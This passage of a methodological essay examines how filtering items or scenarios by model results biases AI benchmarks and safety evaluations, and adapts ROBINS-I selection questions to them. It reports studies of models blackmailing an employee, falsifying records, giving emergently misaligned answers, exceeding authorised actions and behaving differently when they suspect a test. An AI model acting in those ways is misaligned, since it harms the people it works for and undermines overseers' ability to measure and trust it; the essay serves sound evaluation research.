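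They also anticipate the objection that anecdotes are good enough for someone worried about the worst case. They agree that anecdotes can reveal a risk, but compare relying on them to judging a tennis player by one bad line call, which could be cheating or an honest mistake. Another objection they expect is that researchers should accept weak evidence because the stakes are so high. They answer that importance shouldn't change how anyone assesses the evidence, and that unreliable work would damage the whole field's credibility.

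The objectors have a point when the decision is whether to investigate, because a single confirmed case of blackmail in a test is a good reason to look for more. But a company choosing between two mitigations, or deciding whether a model is safer than the last one, needs to know how often the behavior occurs, and it can't infer that from proof that the behavior is possible.

### The emergent misalignment questions

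A real case closely resembles the worked example. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original researchers selected their eight main questions afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior". The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on those eight questions, but 6% of the time on 48 questions the researchers had registered in advance.

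The ratio is a little over three to one, compared with about four to one between the fresh runs and the full pool in the worked example. The two sets of questions could differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap. The original researchers deserve credit for publishing more than the eight questions, because readers could not otherwise have measured the gap. Summerfield and colleagues single out the same study as a good example of testing when a harmful behaviour generalises.

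Schreiber and Goldstein wrote 240 new prompts designed not to lead the model towards harmful answers, and GPT-4o again became more misaligned after training on insecure code. However, only two of 12 open models showed the effect consistently when the researchers repeated the training.

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar pattern with a related effect, in which harmful material in a model's prompt makes its other answers misaligned. Bad financial advice had this effect when the prompt presented it as demonstrations, but hardly at all when the prompt presented it as documents. On 35 questions unrelated to the advice, the rates of misaligned answers were 28.6% with demonstrations and 1.1% with documents. The gap was about twice as large, at 53 to 58 percentage points, on another set of questions that the researchers had designed to bring out misaligned traits. The paper acknowledges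 that its higher rates come from the choice of questions.

Even when no scenarios are dropped, the measured rate depends on the test conditions. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models to fill in records, such as tax reports, from a fixed set of facts. The models falsified 1.2% of the records on average, but 24.8% when the prompt also contained a line that implied what to report. Neither figure is the models' true rate of dishonesty. A team that piloted both versions and kept the second would collect many more examples of falsification, but would also report a much higher rate. Qi and colleagues recommend always reporting a rate together with the condition that produced it.

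### Explaining why a model misbehaved

Researchers often remove one feature from a scenario to see whether it caused the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues describe how pruning can make this test misleading. A team writes a scenario in which a company plans to replace the model, sees no misbehaviour, and rewrites the scenario until some appears. It then deletes the threat of replacement, changes nothing else, and finds less misbehaviour. The team concludes that the model was trying to protect itself, but one would expect less misbehaviour even if the threat had no effect.

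Part of that fall is noise, which fresh runs would remove. The rest can come from the wording. Suppose that each wording has a true rate of either 2% or 30%, in the same proportions as the 100 scenarios, and that its rate with the threat is independent of its rate without it. The team searches until it finds a wording with a 30% rate when the threat is present. Without the threat, a wording chosen this way will have a rate of 7.6% on average. Because the team tuned only the version with the threat, the gap would remain even if it ran both versions 1,000 times, although the threat makes no difference on average across all possible wordings.

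Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing each rewrite on randomly chosen combinations of the features under study, such as threats, goals and oversight. They kept changes that raised misbehaviour across the combinations, instead of tuning the combination they expected to be worst. They also picked the test models at random to avoid fitting the scenarios to a single model's weaknesses.

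These precautions make their comparisons more believable. When giving a model a goal, or a conflict with its users' goals, had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Tuning on random combinations shouldn't produce that pattern by itself. The researchers accept that it is hard to check how well the precautions worked, and that they still optimised their scenarios to produce misbehaviour, so it is unclear how well the results apply to ordinary use. Some models never misbehaved in some scenarios, even after the rewriting. One of the main analyses leaves out six of the 23 models because their data were inconclusive, which is most likely to happen with models that rarely misbehave.

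### What safety studies disclose

The best-known recent example of a tuned scenario is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), in which a model working as a company's email assistant could blackmail an employee over an affair. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the study lists the changes made to bring out such behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues say the study's supplementary material acknowledges that the scenario put strong pressure on the model and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal.

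That is more disclosure than many benchmarks provide, and it is enough to establish that the study shows models can blackmail people in a situation built to encourage it. The blackmail rates are not estimates of how often this would happen in real offices. A reader can work out the direction of the bias from a list of changes, but to work out its size, they would also need the number of versions the team tried and the results on the versions it abandoned.

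OpenAI's safety tests for GPT-5.5 include a set of difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns in the model's system card that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Comparisons between models on these tests also need care, because the models whose failures supplied the cases are at a disadvantage against any later model, for the same reason as the first model in the worked example.

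In the announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes a test it built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measured whether a model facing a hard or impossible task would go beyond what it was authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. If the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol or a closely related model, OpenAI in effect selected the scenario because that model had failed in it, and the 48-point gap would overstate how much safer the new model is in general. The gap would still be good evidence that OpenAI had fixed this particular problem.

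OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training the model and how one of them related to the incident. The update also says that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Readers need to know when the tests were built because a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, to pass a test that already exists.

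Publishing results for each scenario is more useful than a general warning. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gives the misbehaviour rate for each of its 40 scenarios, pooled over 12 models. The first six rates range from 25.0% to 83.3% and average about 58%. The three highest of those six average 76%, so keeping only those scenarios would have raised the average by about 18 percentage points. Readers can calculate the average for any subset and check whether a few extreme scenarios dominate the total. But the published rates don't cover drafts that never reached the benchmark.

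Qi and colleagues tested whether telling a model that it is being evaluated changes its behaviour. They disclose, as many papers would not, that they chose the main comparison for the record-filling task after seeing the results of other comparisons. They also list the 88 runs they excluded from the planned 39,165, which left 39,077 for analysis. These exclusions are too few to affect the overall averages much, but the late choice of comparison could matter more. Because it is disclosed, readers can give that one result less weight without distrusting the rest.

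A study can also borrow conditions that were already filtered by outcome. Qi and colleagues adapted many of their conditions from earlier evaluations, which is a reasonable way to make results comparable. But conditions that produced no misbehaviour are less likely to be published, so borrowed conditions may lean towards those that produce it, even if the borrowers dropped nothing.

### Alignment Forecasting removes the bad results

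Some safety filters do the opposite and keep the material on which models behave well. *Alignment Forecasting*, which is about predicting whether a training dataset will make a model misaligned, measures misalignment with multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o drafted the questions, and GPT-5.4 then removed any that seemed ambiguous, malformed or unrealistic. Only the last stage filtered questions by models' choices, using three frontier models and a 20% limit.

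With ten runs per question, a model exceeds that limit if it picks the misaligned option at least three times. The worked example used the same threshold, but to keep scenarios rather than drop them. If the team there had dropped the scenarios with three or more cases, about 88 would have remained, with a rate of 3.1% in the pilot and 4.4% on fresh runs, compared with 7.6% for the whole pool. The real filter is stricter because it removes a question if any one of its three models exceeds the limit.

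The builders believe the rejected questions are ambiguous, which is plausible for some of them because the models in the filter are fairly well aligned and GPT-5.4 may have missed the ambiguity. But GPT-5.4 had already removed the questions it considered ambiguous, so some of those rejected at the last stage may be clear questions that a frontier model answers badly. People could read a sample of the rejected questions to estimate how many.

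The filter makes GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite look aligned by construction, but none of them is among the 17 models whose training outcomes the study forecasts. The study compares each of those 17 with itself on the same questions before and after training. Neither measurement comes from the filter run, so the comparison is fair for the questions that remain.

The filter could still affect how often the study finds a change. Before training, the 17 models choose the misaligned option only about 3% of the time. This may be partly because the filter removed the questions most likely to draw misaligned answers. A higher starting rate, according to the study, leaves less room for a measured increase. Several of the 17 are older OpenAI models, which may share some of GPT-5.4's tendencies. The rates therefore describe questions that frontier models rarely get wrong and don't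 measure misalignment in general.

### JMedEthicBench checks its own filter

Few studies test whether their filter favoured the models used in it, but *JMedEthicBench* does so in an appendix. Its filter kept an item only if at least two of five models refused it. The five models came one each from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen families, so the filter might have inflated those families' safety scores.

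The filter could noticeably bias refusal rates. Suppose each of the five models refuses 40% of the questions, and their refusals are unrelated. Two or more models will refuse about 66% of the questions, and each model will have refused 53% of that subset in the filter run. A sixth model that has the same tendency but wasn't used in the filter will still refuse 40% of the subset. In reality, some questions are more obviously harmful than others, so the models' refusals overlap. This would raise the sixth model's rate too and narrow the gap.

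For four of the five model families, the final evaluation included only versions that were not used in the filter. The exception was the Claude family, because Claude Sonnet 4 was used in both. According to the appendix, Sonnet 4 should outscore the other Claude models if the filter gave it an advantage, but it scored 9.06 out of 10 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 9.36.

Testing whether the filter helped Sonnet 4 requires comparing its score with what it would have scored on unfiltered questions. Opus 4.1's higher score doesn't show that the filter made no difference. Opus 4.1 may be safer than Sonnet 4, in which case Sonnet 4 could have gained half a point from the filter and still come second. The two models also belong to the same family, and if Claude models tend to refuse the same questions, the filter helped both. The same comparison with the third Claude model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, would suggest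 that the filter did help Sonnet 4. The three models average 8.81, so Haiku must have scored about 8.0, a point below Sonnet 4.

The appendix then compares whole families with three models from outside the filter, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2.

| Group | Models | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Outside the filter | 3 | 6.17 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
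| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |

It argues that a systematic bias would have put all five families above the outside group. That would follow only if the families were equally safe to begin with. Gemini could have gained from the filter and still scored below Grok-4 and the others. The table does rule out a bias large enough to outweigh every real difference between families.

The appendix also reports that without Claude and GPT, the remaining filter families average 5.96, slightly below the outside group. It excludes these two because both are known for strong safety training. They are also the two highest-scoring families, so excluding them selects on the outcome and would hide a filter advantage if they had received most of it.

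The 15 models from the filter families did not differ significantly from the three outside models (p = 0.30), but a test with only three models in one group could easily miss a real difference. A separate estimate of the gap ranged from 0.03 to 2.11 points, so the advantage could be almost zero or very large. The gap also combines any effect of the filter with real differences in safety.

The appendix concludes that the scores reflect genuine differences in safety, but it also acknowledges that there were few outside models and that it can't fully rule out an effect of the filter. This caveat is better supported than the conclusion. Claude's and GPT's leads of more than two and a half points over the outside group are probably too large for the filter alone to explain, but small differences between a filter family and an outside model are much less certain. The appendix recommends that future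 benchmarks use people or fully independent models to decide which questions to keep.

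## Designs and analyses that limit the bias

Some remedies correct only for noise in a filter run, while others also correct for model-specific difficulty, which arises when a filter drops items the reference model can answer and keeps items other models can answer. The table applies the remedies to the earlier example, in which A, the reference model, and B are equally accurate over the whole pool, so B's true lead is zero.

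| Remedy | Noise | Model-specific difficulty | B's apparent lead | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Remains | Remains | 30 points | None |
| Report the whole pool or a random sample of it | Removed | Removed | 0 | Runs on many easy items |
| Filter by a fixed rule that ignores results | Removed | Mostly removed | About 0 | The set may stay too easy |
| Filter with an outside model, equally related to A and B | Removed | Balanced | 0 | Such a model is hard to find |
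| Filter with several models | Reduced | Spread over the panel | Depends on the panel | More filter runs |
| Fresh runs for every model | Removed | Remains | 18 points | One more run per model |
| Select on half the runs, score on the other half | Removed | Remains | 18 points | Fewer runs for each job |

### Reporting the whole pool

Reporting scores on the whole pool often takes less work than it seems. The filter run already covers every item, so in the invented exam the team has an unbiased score for the old model, 600 out of 1,000. It only has to run the new model on the 600 items it deleted. If that is too many, 200 items drawn at random from the whole pool give each model's score with a typical error of about 3.5 points.

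A reader can use the old model's score to check whether a sample was random. If the filter kept only the items the old model failed, and these made up 40% of the pool, the old model should score about 60% on a random sample of the pool. A much lower score suggests that the sample contains too many of the retained items.

The pool also contains broken items, which the team can leave out without causing bias if reviewers judged them without seeing any model's results. The easy items have to stay, so two strong models may score only a point or two apart. The retained set is still useful for distinguishing them, but claims about their general ability should be based on the pool.

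### Filtering without the compared models' results

A team can narrow its pool of items with a rule that doesn't depend on model results, such as keeping only graduate-level questions. A rule meets this condition if someone who had never run a model could apply it and get the same list.

Difficulty labels assigned in advance only roughly predict which questions a model gets wrong. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested three GPT models on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions labelled easy, middle or hard. GPT-5.4 scored 64% on the easy questions, 70% on the middle ones and 53% on the hard ones. On olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, it scored higher at difficulty 9 (50%) than at difficulty 8 (44%). Filtering on these labels would make a test harder, but much less than filtering on model results would.

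The team also has to fix the rule before it sees any results. Li cites a study in which Llama and Qwen models were nearly tied. Sorting held-out questions by two features that predicted which family would do better turned the tie into a lead of 6 to 11 points for either family. Someone who knew which family the features favoured could have used them to decide which one won.

A dated plan is good evidence that researchers didn't choose a rule after seeing the results, and so is keeping a rule that performed poorly. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied how to detect AI agents that fail without raising an error in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*. They decided in advance to score each run by its most abnormal step. This method was best, or tied for best, on only 3 of 13 datasets, but they kept it for all of them.

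If a team does filter on results, it can use the results of a model that isn't in the comparison. Chance failures by the compared models then don't affect which items are kept, but the comparison is fair only if both models resemble the filter model equally. Otherwise the model that resembles it more loses points, as model C did in the earlier example.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, show how much the choice of filter model can matter. They picked 100-item subsets to separate models and scored six Qwen3 models on them. On all of PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the smallest Qwen3 model scores 13% and the largest 28%. On items chosen using the Qwen3 models' own results, the gaps between neighbouring models were about six times as large as on the full set, which puts the largest model some 93 points ahead of the smallest. On items chosen using other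 models' results, the gaps were 3.3 times as large, or about 50 points in total. On GPQA, a set of graduate science questions, the gaps were 2.9 times as large on items chosen using Qwen3 results and 1.5 times as large on items chosen using other models' results.

Some of this widening is legitimate, because the subsets leave out items on which the models don't differ. But on both benchmarks, nearly half of the gap appeared only when the team selected items using the models it was comparing. The outside group wasn't entirely unrelated to those models, since it included one that DeepSeek had built on an older Qwen model. Readers should check whether the models used for selection share a developer or base model with the models being compared, and whether any were trained on each other's outputs.

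### Using several filter models

Few models are truly unrelated, so many teams filter with a panel of models. A panel reduces the bias only if no single model can remove an item. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, any model on the panel could remove an exact-match question. Under a majority rule, one model's chance failure often doesn't affect whether an item is kept.

The best check is to leave a model out of its own filter. Claude Sonnet 4 was in both the filter and the final evaluation of *JMedEthicBench*. The builders could have rescored every model on only the questions that at least two of the other four filter models refused. These questions are all in the retained set, so the check would need no new runs. If Sonnet 4's score fell by more than other models' scores, including it in the filter had probably raised its score.

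Zheng and Yang, in a study that Li describes, applied the same idea to groups of models. They used results from half of the models' owners to look for items that behave similarly across model families, then scored the other half's models on those items. The overall ranking changed little, but near-tied models from different families swapped places more often than they did on random subsets of similar difficulty.

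### Fresh runs and split halves

Fresh runs should be routine, because even current models' results are noisy. Xu and Wu ran every item 50 times on each model. When they drew one run per model at random, they found 396 cases in which an item switched between right and wrong from one version to another. Only 207 of these matched a reliable change in the same direction.

A reader can confirm that a team used fresh runs by looking for a statement that it finalised the list of items first, then ran every model the same number of times with the same settings. If the reference model scores exactly zero on several hundred items, the team has probably reused the filter run. Developers retire old models, so a fresh run may be impossible a year later. Xu and Wu released all the model responses they collected, so others can reanalyse them without access to the models.

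A team that already has many runs per item can select items using half of the runs and score on the other half. Engstrom and colleagues did this by holding back some of the votes on each photograph. Like a fresh run, this does not correct for model-specific difficulty.

Splitting the items helps when a choice applies to every item, such as a prompt, a scoring threshold or the best of several models. It doesn't help a team decide which items to keep, because A's failures in one half don't show which items A would fail in the other. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates how much of a leaderboard's top score is due to luck by repeatedly drawing smaller sets of tasks, and validates the method with sample splitting. Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The method assumes that the tasks are a random sample, so it can't correct for a filter that determined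 which tasks were included.

### Weighting items by their chance of being kept

Inverse-probability weighting, a method from survey statistics, can sometimes undo a filter's effect. An item that had a one in ten chance of staying in the set counts ten times, because it stands for itself and nine similar items that the team dropped.

Suppose the old model gets 600 of 1,000 items right. The team keeps the 400 items the model got wrong and a random 60 of the 600 it got right, then runs a new model on these 460.

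| Old model's result | Items kept | New model correct | Weight | Weighted correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 400 of 400 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Right | 60 of 600 | 48 | 10 | 480 |

Without weights, the new model scores 248 out of 460, or 54%. With them, it scores 680 out of 1,000, or 68%, which is a fair estimate for the whole pool. The typical error is about 3 points, because 60 items represent 600. The weights account for both noise and model-specific difficulty. They also correct the old model's filter run, where counting its 60 successes as 600 restores its score of 60%.

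If the team deletes all 600 successes, as in the original exam, the method fails. Those items had no chance of being kept, so no weighting of the retained items can account for them. The new model's 200 correct answers would then be compatible with any score from 20% to 80% on the pool.

A team can also use repeated runs to estimate the chance that the filter keeps each item. If the old model fails an item 10% of the time, a filter based on one run would keep that item one time in ten, so its weight is 10. An item with a 1% failure rate would get a weight of 100, and a few such items could dominate the result. Items that the old model never fails still have no usable weight. It is much easier to keep a small random sample of the items that the filter would drop and record the chance of keeping each one. A reader should check that the paper reports this chance for every kind of item and that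 it is never zero.

### Adjusting for difficulty

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, rated each image's difficulty from 0 to 10 by how often earlier models had misclassified it, then built test sets with a larger share of hard images. They plotted each network's accuracy at five levels of difficulty and averaged the five values, weighting each by that level's share of the original images. This gave an estimate of the network's score on the original images.

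| Image set and network | Score on the harder set | Estimated original score | Measured original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 photographs, convolutional network | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR10 photographs, simple network | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images, simple network, classes balanced | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

The first two estimates are accurate because the hard images were typical of their level. In the last row, the researchers also balanced the types of clothing among the hard images. This changed which images made up each level, and the estimate was almost 4 points too high. Another of their sets had no images at the easiest level, which leaves a gap in the curve.

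Difficulty curves depend mainly on the kept items being typical of their difficulty level. Filtering on one model's failures breaks this condition for that model. If the team keeps only the items that model A failed, A scores zero at every level in the filter run, and reweighting the levels can't correct that. Difficulty curves therefore correct for a harder mix of items, but not for one model's particular weaknesses or for reusing the filter run's results.

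Item response theory, a framework from educational testing, builds difficulty into a statistical model. Each AI model has an ability, and each item has a difficulty on the same scale. Items also have a discrimination, which measures how strongly the chance of success depends on ability. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use this version:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

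If discrimination is 1, a model with an ability of 1 should get 73% of items right at difficulty 0 and 27% at difficulty 2. Scores of 27% on a hard filtered set and 73% on an easy one can therefore indicate the same ability. The theory can also help find bad items. Sung and colleagues give the example "What is a capital of Georgia?", which has two correct answers, Atlanta and Tbilisi. More ability hardly helps with that question, so its discrimination is close to zero.

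This approach assumes that a single ability explains all of a model's results. Li cites evidence against this assumption from descendants of Llama and Qwen. Among models with the same total score, the two families differed substantially on more than a third of the items in five of six benchmarks. Item response theory also can't correct the results of a reused filter run. If a model has no correct answers, lower estimates of its ability always fit the data better, so there is no best estimate. A sound analysis estimates item difficulties from the unfiltered pool, using models outside the comparison.

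Sung and colleagues used the theory to build AdvScore, which measures whether a dataset is still harder for models than for people. For each question, it subtracts skilled models' estimated chance of answering correctly from that of skilled people. It reduces the difference if experts' chances vary widely and increases it if the question discriminates well. With models released up to 2024, the researchers' own dataset, AdvQA, scored 0.31 and an older one, TrickMe, scored 0.13. Two others, FM2 and Bamboogle, scored −0.07 and −0.21, so models had overtaken people on them. TrickMe had the highest score with 2020's models, but its score fell sharply afterwards.

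AdvScore is useful for deciding when a filtered dataset has stopped being hard. It compares people with models, so it doesn't show whether one model is better than another. It also doesn't undo the effects of a filter, and a team could raise the score by keeping questions that people answer correctly and models get wrong. Human answers are also expensive to collect. AdvQA used 1,839 responses from 172 people for its 182 questions.

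### Screening whole benchmarks

Xu and Wu wanted to know on how many items performance drops when a customer upgrades from one GPT model to the next. Items that every version always passes, or always fails, can't reveal a drop. They therefore took 30 random items from each of 11 benchmarks and ran every item ten times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as useful if at least one model got it right between 10% and 90% of the time. For each of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, they chose the benchmark with the largest share of useful items, if that share was at least 35%.

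The main study used random samples from SuperGPQA and from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and every prompt in the instruction-following test IFBench, so it didn't select individual items by their results. The main analysis excluded the screening outputs and used only fresh runs. Depending on the upgrade and benchmark, results became reliably worse on 4% to 15% of items and reliably better on 7% to 17%.

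Those figures are probably too high for ordinary benchmarks, because the screen favoured benchmarks on which these three models are inconsistent. In the screening data, 57% of items were useful in the three chosen benchmarks, compared with 26% in the seven rejected ones. The screening run for the remaining benchmark didn't finish. If reliable changes are roughly proportional to useful items, a typical rejected benchmark would show about half as many. Some of the difference is luck, since a share estimated from 30 items is accurate only to within about 9 points. Xu and Wu acknowledge that their estimates apply to "informative benchmarks", not arbitrary workloads.

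The rule also misses some large changes. If GPT-5.4 always fails an item and both later models always pass it, the item doesn't count as useful, because no model's pass rate is between 10% and 90%. The screen could therefore reject a benchmark on which the later models clearly improved. It does treat the three versions alike, so it has no obvious tendency to favour one of them.

### Choosing a baseline on half the data

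Naagarajan and Streif also evaluated methods for naming the step at which an agent's failure became unavoidable. On one dataset, a rule that always names the last step is right 96% of the time. They therefore compared each method with the best of three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. Picking the best rule on the same data used to score it introduces another winner's curse, which inflates the baseline and makes the method look worse than it is.

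To avoid this, they choose the rule on a random half of each dataset, score it on the other half, and average over 2,000 random splits. They report that the bias this removed averaged 1.1 points across seven datasets. The largest correction, 4.6 points, was on a set of only 47 failures, where it raised a method's advantage from 17.0 to 21.6 points. No advantage changed sign, so the choice of rule didn't drive the conclusions.

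The correction is probably slightly too large. The best rule is harder to identify from half the data than from all of it, so the new baseline tends to be slightly too low. On average, the true value should lie between the corrected and uncorrected figures.

Splitting the data also doesn't correct for considering only three rules. When Naagarajan and Streif allowed any fixed step number, always naming the second step was right 26.0% of the time on one dataset, compared with 14.2% for the original three rules. The best result in the paper that introduced that dataset was 25.4%, which is below the new baseline.

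The labels are another problem. Only 11% of the 596 failures had a step after which the researchers could verify that success was impossible. For the others, the step labeled as the correct answer is by convention the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. Both halves of the data follow this convention, so splitting the data can't remove its effect.

### What a paper should report

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) is a good example of brief disclosure. It examined 56 benchmarks and excluded eight, four for saturation and four because their model rankings were unreliable. Both exclusion criteria used model results, but the paper lists all eight excluded benchmarks.

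A paper that filters items or scenarios should give:

- the size of the candidate pool, including drafts that the team rewrote or abandoned
- the exact rule for keeping an item, and when the team fixed it
- every reference model, with its version and settings
- the number of runs per item, both in the filter run and in the final results
- the number of items retained after each step, with human review counted separately
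- whether any reported score reuses outputs from the filter run

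## Answering the ROBINS-I selection questions for a filtered study

A paper that reports all of this gives an assessor enough information to complete Domain 3 of ROBINS-I, which covers selection. The developers wrote its eight signalling questions, numbered 3.1 to 3.8, for studies of patients, so the questions need rewording for items and models. Before answering them, the assessor has to decide exactly which result to judge and what trial to compare it with.

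### Fixing the result and its target trial

The assessor first writes down one numerical result, precisely enough to distinguish it from every other result in the paper. For example, "30% against 0% on the 400 retained items, one run per model" is precise enough, but "the new model is better" is too vague. Each important result needs its own assessment. Cochrane recommends concentrating on the results that a review will put in its summary tables, which for a benchmark usually means the headline comparison. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial*, also warn against choosing results by the ratings they are likely to get.

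Next comes the target trial. It has the same eligibility criteria as the study, but a trial must be able to apply its criteria before it starts. No trial of folic acid could enrol only the pregnancies that will end in a live birth. In the same way, no trial of two models could admit only the items that the old model is about to fail. The target trial for a filtered benchmark therefore depends on when the filtering happened:

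- If the team filtered on earlier outputs that don't count towards the result, "items the old model failed in an earlier run" is a legitimate criterion, like the failed first drug in the blood pressure study. The target trial covers the retained set.
- If the team filtered on outputs that do count, or filtered after the compared models had started on the items, every item was eligible at the start. The target trial covers the candidate pool.

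When several people assess the same result, Sterne and colleagues want them to agree on these entries before working separately. Otherwise, two assessors with different target trials in mind will give different answers to question 3.3.

The 2025 form also has a short screening section. If the method of measuring the outcome was inappropriate, the result is rated at critical risk and the assessor can stop. Wrong answer keys are a problem of this kind. The physics audit of *Humanity's Last Exam* found faults in at least 43% of the questions, which is a good reason to answer "probably yes" to the screening question about measurement for any claim about how much physics a model knows. The filter probably made that problem worse, but it is still a measurement fault and doesn't belong in Domain 3.

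### The questions reworded

| Question | Wording for items and models |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | Does the result count everything from the model's first output on an item? |
| 3.2 | If so, did the team ignore what happened in an early part of the run? |
| 3.3 | Did the team choose items using something it observed after the comparison began? |
| 3.4 | If so, did the choice depend more on one model's answers than on the other's? |
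| 3.5 | If so, did it depend on whether answers were right, or on something that affects this? |
| 3.6 | If so, did the analysis correct for the choice? |
| 3.7 | If not, did further analyses show that the choice hardly mattered? |
| 3.8 | If not, is the bias so severe that nobody should combine the result with others? |

Questions 3.1 and 3.2 are about follow-up time. *ROBINS I detailed guidance* (2016) gives the example of a study of remote monitoring for people with chronic lung or heart disease. Patients had to survive for several weeks after leaving hospital before they could get the monitoring, so nobody in that group could die during those weeks, and the treatment looked better than it was. An exam question given to a model has no such period, so the assessor can answer "yes" to 3.1 and "no" to 3.2. *Applying the ROBINS-I tool to natural experiments* reports that even some medical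 users were unsure whether the older version of 3.1 can apply to outcomes that aren't events. The two questions matter for long agent runs if the team ignores the first hour or counts only runs that lasted a certain number of steps.

To answer 3.3, the assessor needs to know which outputs the team used for filtering and whether those outputs also appear in the result. Papers often leave this out. For RoB 2, the sister tool for randomised trials, Higgins and colleagues reserve "no information" for cases where even a "probably" would be unreasonable. If a paper describes its items as ones that leading models fail, and the reference model scores zero on hundreds of them, "probably yes" is a better answer than "no information". Assessors can also look at the benchmark's code and earlier versions, or write to its builders.

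### Whose answers decided what stayed

In its original wording, question 3.4 is about whether what influenced selection was associated with the intervention. For benchmarks, it helps to apply this to individual answers instead of items, since only the old model's answers had to be wrong for an item to stay in the invented exam. Read literally, the question gives the wrong answer. Each item is kept or removed for both models at once, so selection would never differ between them and no filter could cause selection bias, which the invented exam shows is false.

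| Filter | Answer to 3.4 |
|---|---|
| One of the two compared models | Yes |
| A panel that includes one of them | Probably yes |
| A relative of one of them, such as an earlier version | Probably yes, but the effect may be small |
| An unrelated third model | Probably no |
| Both models, under a rule that treats them alike | Probably no |

Lee and colleagues' study of ways to choose the best of 50 answers is a real case where the response is "no". They excluded questions for which none of the 50 answers was correct. This filter used outputs that count towards the result, but it applied to every method in the same way.

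The hardest case is a filter model related to one of the models being compared. The family effect that Li measured on programming tasks was 0.66 points, which is too small to matter for a 10-point lead but could account for most of a 1-point lead. The effect can be much larger for retrained copies of the same model, as in *Beat the AI*. "Probably yes" is the safer answer because the assessor must then ask whether anyone measured the effect.

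Question 3.5 is usually easy to answer by this stage, because most of these filters select on the outcome itself, such as whether the model was right or whether it misbehaved. A filter on something that affects the outcome also counts. For example, a safety team might drop every run in which the model remarked that it might be in a test. A model that suspects a test may behave better, so the dropped runs are probably not typical. The answer is more likely to be "no" if a team drops runs because of random server failures.

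So for a filter that gets past 3.3, the answer to 3.4 usually decides whether there is a problem.

### Correction, severity and the rating

According to the 2016 guidance, assessors would answer "no" to the question about correction for most medical studies, because few researchers used suitable methods and many lacked the data for them. Benchmark builders can correct for selection more easily. If they kept a random sample of the items they would otherwise have dropped and weighted the results to account for the sampling, the assessor can answer "yes" to 3.6. Fresh runs instead produce a new result, which needs its own assessment.

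The 2025 form has no guidance on what counts as a sensitivity analysis for 3.7, but it requires the analysis to demonstrate that the likely impact was minimal. *JMedEthicBench* doesn't meet this standard for its comparisons between models inside and outside the filter, because its estimate of the gap doesn't rule out a large effect. Leaving each model out of its own filter and rescoring it could meet the standard if the scores barely changed.

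Question 3.8 separates serious from critical risk. The assessor should answer "no" unless there is clear evidence that the bias was severe. This default is sensible because reviewers should generally leave out results rated critical when they combine studies.

Version 2 has a diagram that turns the eight answers into a proposed rating, and anyone recording an official rating should follow it. The first version had criteria in words instead. Leaving out the parts about follow-up time, they were:

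| Rating | Criterion in the 2016 guidance |
|---|---|
| Low | The study included everyone who would have been eligible for the target trial |
| Moderate | Selection may have been related to intervention and outcome, but the researchers adjusted for it appropriately |
| Serious | Selection was related to both, though not very strongly, and adjustment was impossible |
| Critical | Selection was very strongly related to both, and adjustment was impossible |

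The 2016 version also let assessors rate a domain "no information". Version 2 has only the four ratings, so an assessor can't use that rating for a paper that doesn't describe its filter.

### Four appraisals

The next table shows the answers to the reworded questions for four invented results. The ratings follow from the wording of the 2025 questions and the 2016 criteria. A dash means that an earlier answer made the question unnecessary.

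| | Filter run reused | Both models rerun | Third model's failures | Mitigation on pruned scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3.2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3.4 | Yes | – | Probably no | Yes |
| 3.5 | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| 3.6 | No | – | – | No |
| 3.7 | No | – | – | No |
| 3.8 | Yes | – | – | Probably no |
| Rating | Critical | Low | Low | Serious |
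| Direction | Favours the new model | None predicted | None predicted | Favours the mitigation |

In the original exam, the team counts the filter run towards the result and reports a lead of 30% to zero on the 400 retained items. The comparison therefore began when the old model took all 1,000 items, so the target trial covers all 1,000.

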